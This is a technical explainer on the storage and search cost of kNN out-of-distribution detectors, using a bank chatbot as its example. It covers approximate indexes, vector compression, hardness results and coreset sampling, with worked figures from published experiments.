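Small updates take little computation or storage. If the bank adds 300 questions about swallowed cards, it runs the encoder 300 times and stores another 0.9 MB. Resetting the threshold with 1,000 held-out questions takes 1,000 searches, which on a set the size of CLINC150 is about as much arithmetic as 14 runs of the encoder. If the bank hasn't kept the embeddings of those questions, it also has to run the encoder 1,000 times. An exhaustive search has no index to rebuild, and Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*,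 give this as a reason to avoid an elaborate index when the data change often.

Fine-tuning the encoder further changes all the embeddings, so distances between old and new ones are no longer meaningful. The bank would have to embed every stored question again, which it can do only if it has kept the original texts as well as the vectors.

### Memory traffic and batches

Counting multiplications can be misleading because a chip also has to fetch the numbers from memory. Chern and colleagues describe this with a "roofline" model, which gives an upper limit on the speed *P* of a calculation:

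*P* ≤ min(π, β × *I*).

Here π is the chip's peak number of operations per second, β is the number of bytes per second it can fetch from memory, and *I* is the number of operations it performs per byte.

When a detector scores one input at a time, it reads each stored number once per input, for one multiplication and one addition. At 4 bytes per number, that is half an operation per byte. Nvidia's V100, the card Gulati and colleagues used, reads 900 GB per second, so it can perform at most 450 billion operations per second on this task, compared with its peak of 125 trillion. The chip therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for data, and the search time depends on the size of the reference set in bytes. Reading the 46 MB reference set for CLINC150 takes 0.05 milliseconds.

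The encoder also has to fetch its weights, but it uses each one for all 20 tokens of the input. The V100 fetches the encoder's 42 million working weights (170 MB) in 0.19 milliseconds. The search fetches as much data as the encoder when *N* = 12*Ld*, or about 55,000 examples. For messages that arrive one at a time, the break-even point may therefore be 20 times lower than the one calculated from the number of multiplications. Both fetch times are lower limits, and real programs add other delays.

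With a large batch of inputs, the chip can fetch a stored vector once and compare it with all of them. It then spends most of its time on arithmetic, and the break-even point moves back towards 1.1 million. A bank that checks a year of old messages overnight can use large batches. A live chat assistant has to wait for several messages to arrive or lose most of the benefit.

Searching in batches has two bottlenecks, but both are less serious when embeddings are long. One is memory traffic, because a simple program writes every distance to memory before it looks for the smallest ones. Chern and colleagues calculate that such a program does about *d*/2 operations per byte, where *d* is the length of the embedding. For embeddings of 768 numbers, that is 384 operations per byte, more than the 140 or so that a V100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy.

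The other bottleneck is finding the nearest neighbours, because the fast matrix units in these chips can't do the comparisons. Chern and colleagues found that, for vectors of 128 numbers, an A100 could do only 16 ordinary operations per distance without slowing down, which is too few for an exact method of selecting the neighbours. By the same formula, it could do 96 for vectors of 768 numbers.

### Measured times on text

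Gulati and colleagues timed a kNN detector with *k* = 1 on four text datasets, using a V100 and excluding the encoder's running time. Their times are averages over runs that kept different shares of the classes as ID data, so the numbers of stored examples below are averages too. The last column gives the time a V100 would need to read the stored vectors once.

| Dataset | Stored examples | Test texts | Total time | Time per text | Fetching the vectors once |
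|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 4,500 | 3,080 | 1.68 s | 0.55 ms | 0.02 ms |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7,500 | 1,885 | 1.41 s | 0.75 ms | 0.03 ms |
| CLINC150 | 15,000 | 5,500 | 7.01 s | 1.27 ms | 0.05 ms |
| AG News | 70,500 | 7,600 | 18.50 s | 2.43 ms | 0.24 ms |

The measured times are 10 to 36 times longer than fetching the vectors would take, even if the detector scored the texts one by one. In a single large batch, a V100 would do the arithmetic for all 5,500 CLINC150 texts in about a hundredth of a second, but the measured time was 7.01 seconds. Most of that time must have gone into something else, such as moving data between the processor and the graphics card or starting many small calculations.

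The times also grow more slowly than the reference set. AG News had almost 16 times as many stored examples as Banking77 but took only 4.5 times as long per text. This makes it risky to extrapolate from these datasets to a much larger one. It also means that a faster method in the same comparison may be faster partly because it is better implemented.

### Why two papers disagree about ImageNet

The largest reference set with published measurements for exact kNN detection is ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images. The network ResNet-50 turns each image into 2,048 numbers. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a kNN detector took about 15.6 milliseconds per image and used nearly 20 GiB of storage. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) gives about 10 GB for a search index over the same training set.

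The storage formula explains the difference:

- At 4 bytes per number, 1,281,167 × 2,048 × 4 = 10.5 billion bytes, or 10.5 GB.
- At 8 bytes per number, the result is 21.0 billion bytes. A GiB is 2<sup>30</sup> bytes, about 7% more than a GB, so this is 19.5 GiB.

Yang and colleagues' figure therefore fits one copy of the embeddings at 4 bytes per number. Fang and colleagues' figure fits either one copy at 8 bytes or two copies at 4 bytes. Two copies seem more likely, because Faiss, the search library they used, stores 4-byte numbers in its basic exact index, and a program can keep the original array in memory after copying it into the index. An exact kNN detector for ImageNet needs about 10 GB, so if one uses twice as much, a second copy may be the reason.

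Sun and colleagues also report a shorter search time than Fang and colleagues. Processing an image took them 7.04 milliseconds without the search and 10.31 with it, so the search added about 3.3 milliseconds, a fifth of the 15.6 that Fang and colleagues report. Fetching 10.5 GB in 3.3 milliseconds would require a memory bandwidth of 3,200 GB per second, twice that of an A100, so Sun and colleagues must have searched for several images at once or spread the work over several cards. Fang and colleagues used a card that fetches roughly 900 GB per second, which would need at least 11 or 12 milliseconds to read the data once. Their 15.6 milliseconds is about what one would expect when searching for one image at a time.

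Counting multiplications also predicts the added time fairly well for ResNet-50. The search takes 2.6 billion multiplications per image and the network takes about 4 billion, so the search should add roughly 65% to the time. In Sun and colleagues' test, it added 46%.

### When the cost matters

The search would take the bank little time or storage. If the bank stored as many questions as CLINC150 has and received 10,000 messages a day, Gulati and colleagues' detector would need about 13 seconds of graphics-card time per day. A customer would not notice a delay of 1.3 milliseconds per message, and the 46 MB would fit on almost any machine that can run the encoder. The bank could reasonably choose a different detector because it catches more unsupported questions, but it has little reason to switch for speed.

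The task datasets that usually serve as ID data have only thousands or tens of thousands of examples, however much text the model saw in pretraining. Gulati and colleagues argue that storing the whole ID training set is a particular problem for language models because they have so much training data, but the ID datasets in their own experiments are also this small.

The search takes substantial storage and time when a small encoder works with millions of examples, or when the detector keeps a vector for every token. The faster the encoder, the larger the search's share of the total time. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* reports significant overhead when kNN detectors are used with small, fast models.

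Storage can also become a problem even when each search is fast. Suppose a company runs assistants for 1,000 banks, each with its own 15,000 questions. A message to one bank needs only 11.5 million multiplications, because the detector searches only that bank's questions. But the company has to keep 46 GB of embeddings in memory, or load that bank's 46 MB whenever a message arrives.

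## Searching faster and storing smaller vectors

The company with 1,000 banks could fit its embeddings into far less than 46 GB without discarding any examples. Compression reduces the number of bytes per vector, and an index reduces the number of vectors that the detector compares with each input. Most of these methods introduce errors, which affect a detector differently from a search engine because a detector needs only the distance to the *k*-th neighbour, not the identity of that neighbour.

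### Searching only the nearest clusters

An inverted-file index (IVF) sorts the stored vectors into groups beforehand:

1. A clustering algorithm divides the *N* vectors into *C* clusters and stores the centre of each.
2. The index keeps a list of the vectors in each cluster.
3. The detector compares a new input with the *C* centres and picks the *p* nearest.
4. It measures the distance to every vector in those *p* clusters and ignores the others.

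If the clusters are equally large, this takes *C* + *pN*/*C* comparisons instead of *N*. With 120 clusters and *p* = 5, a search of CLINC150 takes 745 comparisons instead of 15,000. With 10,000 clusters and *p* = 10, a search of 100 million documents takes 110,000 comparisons, about 900 times fewer than an exhaustive search. The index adds only the centres and the lists, so it needs almost no extra memory.

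The search computes exact distances, but it misses any neighbour in a cluster it skips. This mostly affects inputs near the border between two clusters. A larger *p* reduces these errors but takes more time.

### Following links through a graph

A graph index links each stored vector to a few dozen others, most of them nearby. *On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Vector Search* (Daliri, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues, 2026) describes the search that nearly all such indexes use. The search starts at a fixed vector and measures the input's distance to each vector linked to it. It then moves to the vector closest to the input whose links it has not yet followed, and repeats. It usually stops when that vector is farther from the input than the *b*-th closest one found so far, so a larger *b* makes the search slower and more thorough.

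The most widely used version, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), adds sparser layers above a bottom layer that contains every vector. The search crosses long distances in the upper layers and then descends to the bottom one. It can still miss neighbours if no path it follows leads to them.

Graph indexes save time but take up more memory than a plain list, because they store links between vectors as well as the full vectors. A common setting allows 64 links per vector in the bottom layer. At 4 bytes each, these add 256 bytes to an embedding of 3,072 bytes, or about 8%. For 100 million documents, the links would take up about 26 GB.

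HNSW is very fast on large collections. *AQR-HNSW* (2026) reports 15,742 queries per second for ordinary HNSW on SIFT1M, a set of a million image descriptors with 128 numbers each. The rate rose to 47,364 in a version that compresses the vectors, ranks the results a second time and makes better use of the processor's vector instructions.

### Product quantization

Product quantization shortens the vectors themselves. For the CLINC150 reference set, it could work like this:

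1. Cut each embedding of 768 numbers into 96 pieces of 8 numbers.
2. For each of the 96 positions, cluster the 15,000 pieces and keep 256 typical ones.
3. Replace every piece with the number of the most similar typical piece, which fits into one byte.

Each embedding then takes 96 bytes instead of 3,072, and the whole set takes 1.4 MB instead of 46 MB. The table of typical pieces adds 0.8 MB, for a total of 2.2 MB. The company with 1,000 banks would need 2.2 GB instead of 46 GB, or 1.4 GB if all the banks could share one table.

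Searching also takes less computation. The detector compares each piece of a new input with the 256 typical pieces for its position, which takes about 200,000 multiplications. It then finds the squared distance to a stored question by looking up 96 of these results and adding them.

The resulting distances are approximate. In the earlier example with four stored questions, suppose each embedding is split into two pieces of one number each, and each piece has only two typical values. Clustering gives 0.14 and 0.70 for the first piece and 0.70 and 0.98 for the second. Questions 1 and 2 both become (0.70, 0.70), and questions 3 and 4 both become (0.14, 0.98). With *k* = 2, the card question's score falls from 0.17 to 0.03 and the tomato question's from 1.41 to 1.30. Compression can also increase distances. For example, a message identical to question 1 is at distance 0 from the original embedding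 of question 1 but 0.14 from the compressed version.

The kNN language model provides the nearest evidence on text. He and colleagues searched its stored Wikipedia tokens with an index that combines an inverted file with product quantization. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Model | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|
| No search | 18.66 |
| Search with approximate distances | 16.65 |
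| Search with recomputed exact distances | 16.12 |

Using approximate distances therefore lost about a fifth of the benefit of searching. The version with exact distances also used a compressed index to find the neighbours, so the loss comes mainly from errors in the distances rather than missed neighbours. Such errors could also affect kNN detectors, because their score is itself a distance.

A detector can correct most of these errors by using the compressed vectors to find perhaps 50 candidates and then measuring their distances with the original embeddings, which can be stored on disk. Reading from disk was much too slow for the language model, which needed 1,024 neighbours for every token, but the detector needs only about 50 reads per customer message.

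### Fewer bits or fewer dimensions

The simplest way to save memory is to store each number in 2 bytes instead of 4, which is known as half precision. This reduces the 46 MB to 23 MB and needs no clustering or index. Rounding changes each number by at most about 0.05%, so it moves an embedding of length one by at most 0.0005. A shift this small should hardly ever change a decision, provided the program adds up the products at higher precision.

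Storing vectors at half precision may not save enough space if the encoder is small. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, a kNN detector for handwritten digits increased the system's size from 19 MB to 230 MB, even at half precision.

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number of dimensions. It finds the directions in which the stored vectors vary most and keeps only their coordinates along those directions. He and colleagues used it to shorten the language model's vectors before building the index:

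| Text | Original dimensions | Dimensions after PCA | Speed-up | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 1,024 | 512 | 3.6 times | 16.65 to 16.40 |
| Legal texts | 1,536 | 512 | 3.3 times | 12.64 to 11.59 |

Predictions improved even though the vectors contained less information. One possible reason is that the PCA tool also rotates the vectors, which may make product quantization more accurate. On WikiText-103, using fewer than 256 dimensions made predictions clearly worse, and with fewer than 128 the model did worse than it did without search.

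A detector may not benefit in the same way. PCA keeps the directions in which ID data vary most, but an OOD input may stand out in a direction where they hardly vary. The film reviews on which kNN did far worse than Mahalanobis distance may be an example. Dropping dimensions can only shorten distances unless the detector rescales the vectors afterwards, so it could make some OOD inputs look like ID data.

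The closest test, by Sun and colleagues, used images. They compared a network's 2,048-dimensional embeddings with the 128-dimensional output of a later layer, and detection was worse with the shorter vectors on all four OOD sets. They suggest that the shorter vectors preserve less information. However, the later layer was part of the network's contrastive training, so the result may not apply to PCA.

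Random projection avoids this bias because it chooses directions without using the ID data, but its mathematical guarantee is of little use here. A standard formula for keeping all squared distances among 15,000 vectors accurate to within 10% gives over 8,000 dimensions, and the embeddings have only 768.

For CLINC150, the methods compare as follows. The HNSW row assumes that the search follows the links of 50 vectors.

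| Method | Storage | Multiplications per input | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 46 MB | 11.5 million | None |
| Inverted file, 5 of 120 clusters | 46.5 MB | 0.6 million | Missed neighbours |
| HNSW, 64 links per vector | 50 MB | At most 2.5 million | Missed neighbours |
| Product quantization, 96 bytes | 2.2 MB | 0.2 million, plus 1.4 million additions | Distances too short or too long |
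| Half precision | 23 MB | 11.5 million | Very small changes in distance |
| PCA to 256 dimensions | 16 MB | 4 million | Distances too short |

Reducing the arithmetic may not make the search faster on a reference set this small. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, the search library Faiss gave no speed-up on the handwritten digits, so the experiments used exhaustive search.

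### What search errors do to detection

A missed neighbour has the same effect as a deleted example, so it can raise the score but never lower it. With *k* = 2, the card question scores 0.17. If the index missed question 1, the score would be 0.52. If it also missed question 2, the score would be 0.79, and a detector with a threshold of 0.7 would wrongly flag the card question. The tomato question's score is already above the threshold, and missed neighbours can only raise it. An index that measures exact distances therefore causes extra false alarms at a given threshold, but it never lets through an OOD input that exhaustive search would have caught.

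The bank can partly compensate for search errors by setting the threshold with the same index. Suppose that 50 of its 1,000 held-out questions exceed the threshold under exhaustive search, and that search errors raise this number to 60. If the bank scores the held-out questions with the index, it will choose a slightly higher threshold that only 50 of them exceed. But the detector will then accept OOD inputs with scores between the old and new thresholds, unless search errors raise their scores too.

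The density formula gives an idea of how much missing a neighbour affects the distance. If the examples are spread evenly around an input and vary in *m* directions, the *k*-th distance grows in proportion to *k*<sup>1/*m*</sup>. With *m* = 20, missing the nearest neighbour makes the distance about 3.5% longer when *k* = 1, but missing two neighbours makes it only 0.1% longer when *k* = 100. Rare topics, such as exchange rates, are more vulnerable to misses because the index may skip the only cluster that contains questions about them.

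Nobody seems to have published a direct test of how approximate search affects OOD detection on text or images. Sun and colleagues recommend approximate search for large collections but used an exact index in their own experiments.

Recall is the share of the true *k* nearest neighbours that a search finds. In *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, Loh and Lee (2026) tuned three kinds of index, including an inverted file and HNSW, to an average recall of 99% on general search benchmarks, with *k* = 100. The search still missed at least two of the 100 neighbours for 5% to 19% of ordinary queries. After five rounds in which they replaced 10% of one dataset, the share of such queries rose from 13.5% to 22.3% for the inverted file. A bank that keeps adding questions should therefore reset its threshold from time to time, even if its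 customers' messages stay the same.

Misses are much more common when the queries come from a different distribution than the stored vectors, for example when text queries search a collection of image embeddings. Loh and Lee found that 51% to 99.6% of such queries fell below 99% recall when there were no sample queries to tune on. *OOD-DiskANN* (Jaiswal, Krishnaswamy and Garg, 2022) reports that these queries take at least ten times as long at the same recall. *VIBE* (2025), a benchmark for vector indexes, explains that such a query can be far from all the stored vectors, and its nearest neighbours can be far from one another.

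Missing some of the nearest neighbours is a serious problem for a search engine, but it may help a detector. OOD inputs should have high scores, and missed neighbours raise those scores further, so there is no reason to spend ten times as long finding the exact neighbours of an OOD input.

Errors from compressed vectors are less predictable, because they can also lower a score. In some of *VIBE*'s tests with out-of-distribution queries, an inverted file with product quantization did worse than one without it. *Effective and General Distance Computation for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2024) describes methods for learning from sample queries when to skip an exact distance calculation. These methods also degrade on unfamiliar queries. The paper proposes retraining them with about 100 such queries, but the bank has no representative sample of those.

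### Getting exact decisions from an approximate index

A detector can avoid the extra false alarms by running an exhaustive search only on inputs it would otherwise flag. An input passes if at least *k* stored examples lie within the threshold distance τ, so once an index with exact distances finds *k* of them, the input passes even if the search missed others. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 585 of 10,000 messages, so it would need an exhaustive search for about 6% of messages to make the same decisions as an exact kNN detector. This saves much less if most inputs are OOD.

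Skipping searches also worked for the kNN language model. To decide which searches to skip, He and colleagues trained a small network to predict when a search would help. Skipping half of them nearly doubled the speed, from 277 to 530 tokens per second, while raising perplexity only from 16.65 to 16.67.

Loh and Lee's own method, PQR-Search, limits the errors for each query separately. It applies a random rotation to the vectors, then stores a code for each one with one bit per dimension. The rotation makes the errors of these codes predictable. For a new query, the method measures exact distances to vectors in the nearest clusters and uses the *k*-th smallest as a search radius. It then uses the codes to rule out vectors that are almost certainly outside the radius, and measures exact distances only for the rest.

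PQR-Search lets the user choose a target recall and a maximum probability of missing it. This guarantee depends only on the random rotation, so it also covers unfamiliar queries and still holds after updates. Recall fell below the target in 45 of 4,176,000 trials. PQR-Search was 26 times faster than exhaustive search on batches of queries, but on single queries it took 2.5 times as long as HNSW tuned to an average recall of 99%.

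### Why exact search resists shortcuts

An index that must never miss a neighbour can skip a cluster only if nothing in it could be closer than the nearest vector found so far. Suppose every stored question lies within 0.6 of its cluster's centre, and the nearest one found so far is 0.5 away from the new message. A cluster whose centre is 0.9 away could still contain a question only 0.3 away. The search can therefore skip only clusters whose centres are more than 1.1 away, and a bank's questions are probably too similar for many centres to be that far apart. Loh and Lee cite earlier proofs that classical indexes of this kind must examine most of the data in high dimensions.

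Approximate search saves less computation as the required accuracy increases. Locality-sensitive hashing puts similar vectors into the same bucket with high probability and searches only the input's bucket. Among *N* stored vectors, the number of comparisons needed to find one at most *c* times as far away as the true nearest neighbour grows roughly as *N*<sup>1/*c*²</sup>. Daliri and colleagues point out that for a billion vectors and *c* = 2, the formula gives fewer than 200 comparisons. But distances wrong by a factor of two would make most OOD scores useless. At *c* = 1.1 the formula gives 27 million comparisons, and at *c* = 1.01 it gives 665 million.

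Daliri and colleagues also prove that standard graph indexes, including HNSW, have no such guarantee for any *c*. Their counterexample is a set of vectors that are all at right angles to one another and have different lengths. The shortest vector is the nearest neighbour of all the others, followed by the second shortest, and so on. The search therefore visits the vectors in the same order for every query, and has to go through a large share of them on average. The proof relies on no unproven assumption, but the example needs as many dimensions as there are vectors.

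Rubinstein (2018), in *Hardness of Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, proved a more general limit that applies to every kind of index, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). For any small saving δ, there is some accuracy 1 + ε at which no method can answer queries in time *N*<sup>1−δ</sup>, even after preparing the data for any amount of time polynomial in *N*. SETH states that, as the clauses of a logical formula get longer, no algorithm for deciding whether the formula can be true stays substantially faster than trying every combination of truth values.

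SETH is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic released much faster algorithms for this problem. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the result and notes that the consequences researchers had derived from SETH may still be true, but they need other support.

Rubinstein's limit depends on the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. The conjecture concerns the problem of searching two lists of *N* vectors, made up of zeros and ones, for a pair, one from each list, with no position where both have a one. Checking all pairs takes about *N*² steps. The conjecture is that no algorithm can solve the problem in *N*<sup>2−ε</sup> steps, for any fixed ε > 0, once the vectors' length is a large enough multiple of log *N*. Rubinstein turns this problem into a search for close pairs of vectors, so a fast enough index would solve it with *N* quick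 searches and disprove the conjecture.

The conjecture is weaker than SETH, so it may still be true even though SETH has been refuted. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, writes that it remains open and that the new algorithms are not known to solve the orthogonal vectors problem faster. Chukhin also proves a version of it for circuits with a fixed number of layers, using somewhat longer vectors than the conjecture requires. This is only partial support, because ordinary programs are not restricted in this way. *Finding the Farthest in High Dimensions* (2026) derives its limits directly from the conjecture, while Loh and Lee base one of theirs on a version of SETH.

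Rubinstein's limit is therefore neither proved nor refuted, and the case for it is weaker than it was in 2018. It also concerns the hardest possible data, but real embeddings form clusters and vary in fewer directions than they have dimensions, so indexes can search them quickly.

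## Keeping fewer examples

Keeping only *M* of the *N* examples divides both storage and search time by *N*/*M*, and the detector still measures exact distances. But a legitimate message may no longer have a stored example close to it, and how often that happens depends on which examples are deleted.

### A random sample

The simplest method is to keep a random sample. Sun and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs by keeping 1% of the training images and reducing *k* from 1,000 to 10. That left about 12,800 images, or 13 per class, and reduced storage from 10.5 GB to 105 MB. The table gives the average share of OOD images wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images. Its times include running the network.

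| Training | Images kept | *k* | OOD images accepted | AUROC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 1,000 | 54.68% | 84.37% | 10.31 ms |
| Ordinary | 1% | 10 | 54.32% | 84.59% | 7.04 ms |
| Contrastive | 100% | 1,000 | 38.47% | 90.91% | 10.47 ms |
| Contrastive | 1% | 10 | 39.18% | 90.55% | 7.04 ms |

Searching the sample added no measurable time to the network's 7.04 ms. Detection hardly changed, and it improved slightly with ordinary training. The largest change on any single OOD set was 1.4 percentage points. The 54.68% figure appears to be a small error, because the figures for the four OOD sets average 54.43%.

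Sun and colleagues also tried samples of 10% and 50%, ten values of *k* and five random seeds. The best result was about the same for every sample size, but the best *k* was 1,000 for the full set and 10 for the 1% sample.

### Why *k* has to shrink with the sample

In the earlier density formula, *k* and *N* appear only as the fraction *k*/*N*, which is about 0.078% both for 1,000 out of 1.28 million images and for 10 out of 12,800. In both cases the detector measures the distance from the new image within which that share of the ID data lies. If *k* had stayed at 1,000 with only 12,800 images, that distance would have covered 7.8% of the data, the equivalent of 78 whole classes.

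Using a sample makes the measurement noisier. If a region contains about *k* sampled examples, that number varies by roughly √*k*, so the relative error is about 1/√*k*, which rises from 3% for *k* = 1,000 to 32% for *k* = 10. The error bound that Sun and colleagues quote also contains this term.

A large error in the count causes only a small error in the distance. By the same rule as for missed neighbours, a 32% error in the count changes the distance by about 1.6% if the data vary in 20 directions.

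### When *k* is already 1

Text detectors often use only the nearest example (*k* = 1), so *k* cannot be lowered to match a smaller set. In a 1% sample, the nearest example is typically about as far away as the 100th nearest in the full set. For data that vary in 20 directions, the distance to the nearest example grows by about 26% with a 1% sample and about 12% with a 10% sample.

The scores rise unevenly, so the bank cannot simply raise its threshold by 26% and get the same decisions as before. A question about a lost card probably has hundreds of close matches, so the sample will still contain one. A gardening question is far from every example, and its 100th neighbour is hardly farther away than its nearest. Scores rise most for legitimate questions with only one or two close matches, and may end up as high as those of OOD inputs.

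In the earlier example with four stored questions and *k* = 1, the card question scores 0.12 and the tomato question 1.20. With only one of the four stored, the card question would score 0.17, 0.12, 0.52 or 0.79, depending on which one. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector would flag the tomato question in all four cases and wrongly flag the card question in one.

### Rare topics

Suppose 15 of the bank's 15,000 stored questions are about exchange rates. A 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing each one, so its chance of missing all 15 is about 0.99<sup>15</sup>, or 86%. The next table gives the same calculation for larger samples and for an intent with 100 examples, the number each intent has in CLINC150.

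| Share kept | Examples kept | Storage | Chance of missing a topic with 15 examples | Chance of missing an intent with 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 | 0.5 MB | 86% | 36% |
| 5% | 750 | 2.3 MB | 46% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1,500 | 4.6 MB | 21% | Below 0.01% |
| 20% | 3,000 | 9.2 MB | 3.5% | Practically zero |

A 1% sample of CLINC150 would contain no examples of about 55 of its 150 intents. A 1% sample of ImageNet would have only about a one in 400,000 chance of missing a class of average size.

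The ImageNet test also provides little evidence about how sampling affects rare groups, because the full detector did not protect them either. With *k* = 1,000, nearly all the neighbours used to score an image from a group of 15 are outside the group. A text detector with *k* = 1 does protect such a group as long as it keeps all the examples, so sampling can do more harm there.

The bank would not notice this loss in its overall error rates. If exchange-rate questions are as common among customers' messages as among the stored questions, they make up 0.1% of legitimate messages. Flagging all of them would raise the bank's false-alarm rate from 5% to at most 5.1%. But if the bank receives 10,000 messages a day, it would turn away about ten customers daily, all with the same kind of question. The bank should therefore check false alarms separately for each topic.

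With intent labels, the bank can avoid the problem by keeping a fixed number of examples from each intent. Without labels, compressing the vectors may work better than deleting some of them. The product quantization described earlier fits all 15,000 questions into 2.2 MB. The same space holds only about 720 uncompressed embeddings, and a random sample of that size has a 48% chance of including none of the exchange-rate questions.

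### Can a small sample do better?

In outlier detection, which looks for unusual points within one dataset, comparing each point with a tiny sample can work better than comparing it with all the data. Sugiyama and Borgwardt (2013), in *Rapid Distance-Based Outlier Detection via Sampling*, drew 20 points at random and scored every point by its distance to the nearest of the 20. They tested this on 14 real datasets and two synthetic ones, none of which consisted of text embeddings. Average accuracy was highest with 20 sampled points and varied by less than 2% for samples of 5 to 1,000. On 4.9 million records of network traffic, their method took 3.5 seconds, while an exact method based on the fifth-nearest neighbour took 31 days.

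Part of the advantage probably comes from leaving out outliers. If a detector keeps every point, an outlier can have other outliers as close neighbours, which makes it look normal. A small sample is likely to contain few outliers or none. If 1% of the data are outliers, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing none, while a sample of 1,000 contains about ten. The bank's reference set should contain only legitimate questions, so sampling from it would help in this way only if irrelevant messages had been included by mistake.

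Using a small sample also works much like using a large *k*. If 20 points are sampled from 4.9 million, the nearest of them is typically about as far away as the 245,000th nearest point in the full set. At that distance, a few odd examples no longer make inputs near them look familiar. But the exact method used *k* = 5, so the full data might have done just as well with a much larger *k*. On ImageNet, where Sun and colleagues adjusted *k* to the sample size, the smaller set had no consistent advantage.

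A sample just large enough to outline the normal data might also distinguish outliers best, because each added example can bring an outlier's nearest neighbour closer. But added examples can also bring the nearest neighbours of normal points closer, so the net effect could go either way. More varied data also need a larger sample. For example, 20 questions cannot represent 150 intents.

Sugiyama and Borgwardt also tested an older method that draws a new sample for every point it scores. It did worse at every sample size, probably because two equally unusual points could get different scores by chance. A detector should therefore draw one sample and use it for all inputs.

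### Choosing examples that cover the data

Instead of relying on chance, a detector can use a coreset, a small subset chosen to stand in for the whole reference set. Greedy *k*-centre selection, or farthest-point sampling, is a common way to choose one for industrial image inspection. (The *k* in its name is the number of examples to keep, here *M*, and not the *k* of kNN.) It works like this:

1. Keep any one example to start with.
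2. For each remaining example, measure the distance to the nearest one kept so far.
3. Keep the example for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are *M* examples.

Suppose the bank wants to keep two of its four questions and starts with question 1. Question 4 is the farthest from it, at a distance of 0.63, so the method keeps question 4 too. Questions 2 and 3 are each 0.28 from the nearest kept question. With *k* = 1, the card question's score rises from 0.12 to 0.17 and the tomato question's from 1.20 to 1.41. No input's score can rise by more than 0.28, because every deleted question is within that distance of a kept one.

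This largest remaining distance is the covering radius *R*. The greedy method's *R* is at most twice the smallest possible covering radius. The *M* kept examples and the one farthest from them are *M* + 1 examples that all lie at least *R* apart. For any other choice of *M* examples, two of these *M* + 1 would share the same nearest chosen example, and at least one of the two would be *R*/2 or more away from it. The smallest possible covering radius is therefore at least *R*/2.

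A random sample has no such guarantee. If the exchange-rate questions lie farther than *R* from all other questions, the greedy method always keeps at least one of them. But if the bank keeps only 150 of 15,000 questions, *R* may be nearly as large as the distance between unrelated topics, which would make the limit on the scores of little use.

Choosing each example to keep requires computing one distance for every stored example, so choosing *M* examples takes about as much arithmetic as *M* exhaustive searches. Choosing 150 questions from CLINC150 takes 1.7 billion multiplications, as many as encoding two short messages.

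Selection takes much longer if a detector stores many vectors per input. *ProCon* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that inspects photographs of industrial products and gets 784 vectors per image from each of four network layers. Greedy selection took the most computation of any step in preparing the detector, even though it used vectors of 192 numbers instead of 512.

The size of the coreset made little difference in their tests. On one benchmark, the AUROC for whole images was 99.71% with 1% of the vectors, 99.75% with 5% and 99.76% with 10%. Using several coresets helped a simpler version of the detector, which used only one layer and compared each vector with its nearest neighbour. Taking the median score from five coresets, each built from a different random start, raised its AUROC from 99.46% to 99.71% on that benchmark and from 97.75% to 98.22% on another. However,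 five coresets take five times as much storage as one.

### Why greedy selection picks outliers

The greedy method keeps the example farthest from the others, so it is very likely to keep examples that do not belong. Suppose a gardening message with the embedding (0.8, −0.6) were mixed in with the bank's four questions. It is 1.41 from question 1, so the method would choose it next. The customer's tomato question has the same embedding and would then score 0.

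If 10 of the 15,000 stored questions were strays like this, a random 1% sample would have a 90% chance of containing none of them. The greedy method would probably keep most of them, as it does the exchange-rate questions, because it selects examples only by their distance from the other kept examples.

One option is to remove outliers from the bank of stored examples first. Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Simple KNN-Based Outlier Detection Achieves Robust Clustering*, study this for *k*-means, a method that groups points around centres with the objective of minimising the sum of squared distances to them. A single distant point can badly distort the result. To remove *z* outliers, they measure each point's distance to its 2*z*-th nearest neighbour and delete the *z* points with the largest distances. If every true cluster has at least 3*z* points, the *k*-means objective for the remaining data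 is at most nine times the lowest value achievable by removing *z* points.

To remove 10 strays, the bank would look at each question's 20th neighbour. But an exchange-rate question has only 14 others on its topic, so its 20th neighbour belongs to another topic, and the method might delete the question as an outlier. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it applies only to clusters of at least 30. Jiang and Zhou note that very small clusters are hard to distinguish from groups of outliers. Using a nearer neighbour, such as the fifth, would keep the exchange-rate questions, but it would also keep any group of six or more similar strays. The bank could instead have someone read the 100 most isolated questions and delete the irrelevant ones.

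### Favouring dense regions

Greedy selection also gives little weight to how common an example is. A region with thousands of similar questions may keep no more examples than an equally large region with five. *LIBAD* (Sui, Lichau and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in images of battery electrodes. Its detector stores vectors for small patches of good electrodes and scores a new electrode by its most unusual patch. Good electrodes differ only slightly, but the greedy method kept too few patches to represent those differences, so the detector rejected many good electrodes.

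Sui and colleagues changed the rule for choosing the next patch. For each patch, they first add up exp(−(*d*/τ)²) over the distances *d* to its nearest neighbours, where τ is a typical neighbour distance. The sum is large in crowded regions. After rescaling it to a density ρ, and the distance to the nearest kept patch to *r*, they keep the patch with the largest value of

*r* × (1 + λρ).

The weight λ sets how much density counts, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary greedy method. With λ = 0.7 and ρ between 0 and 1, density can increase a patch's value by at most 70%, so a very distant outlier can still be the next choice.

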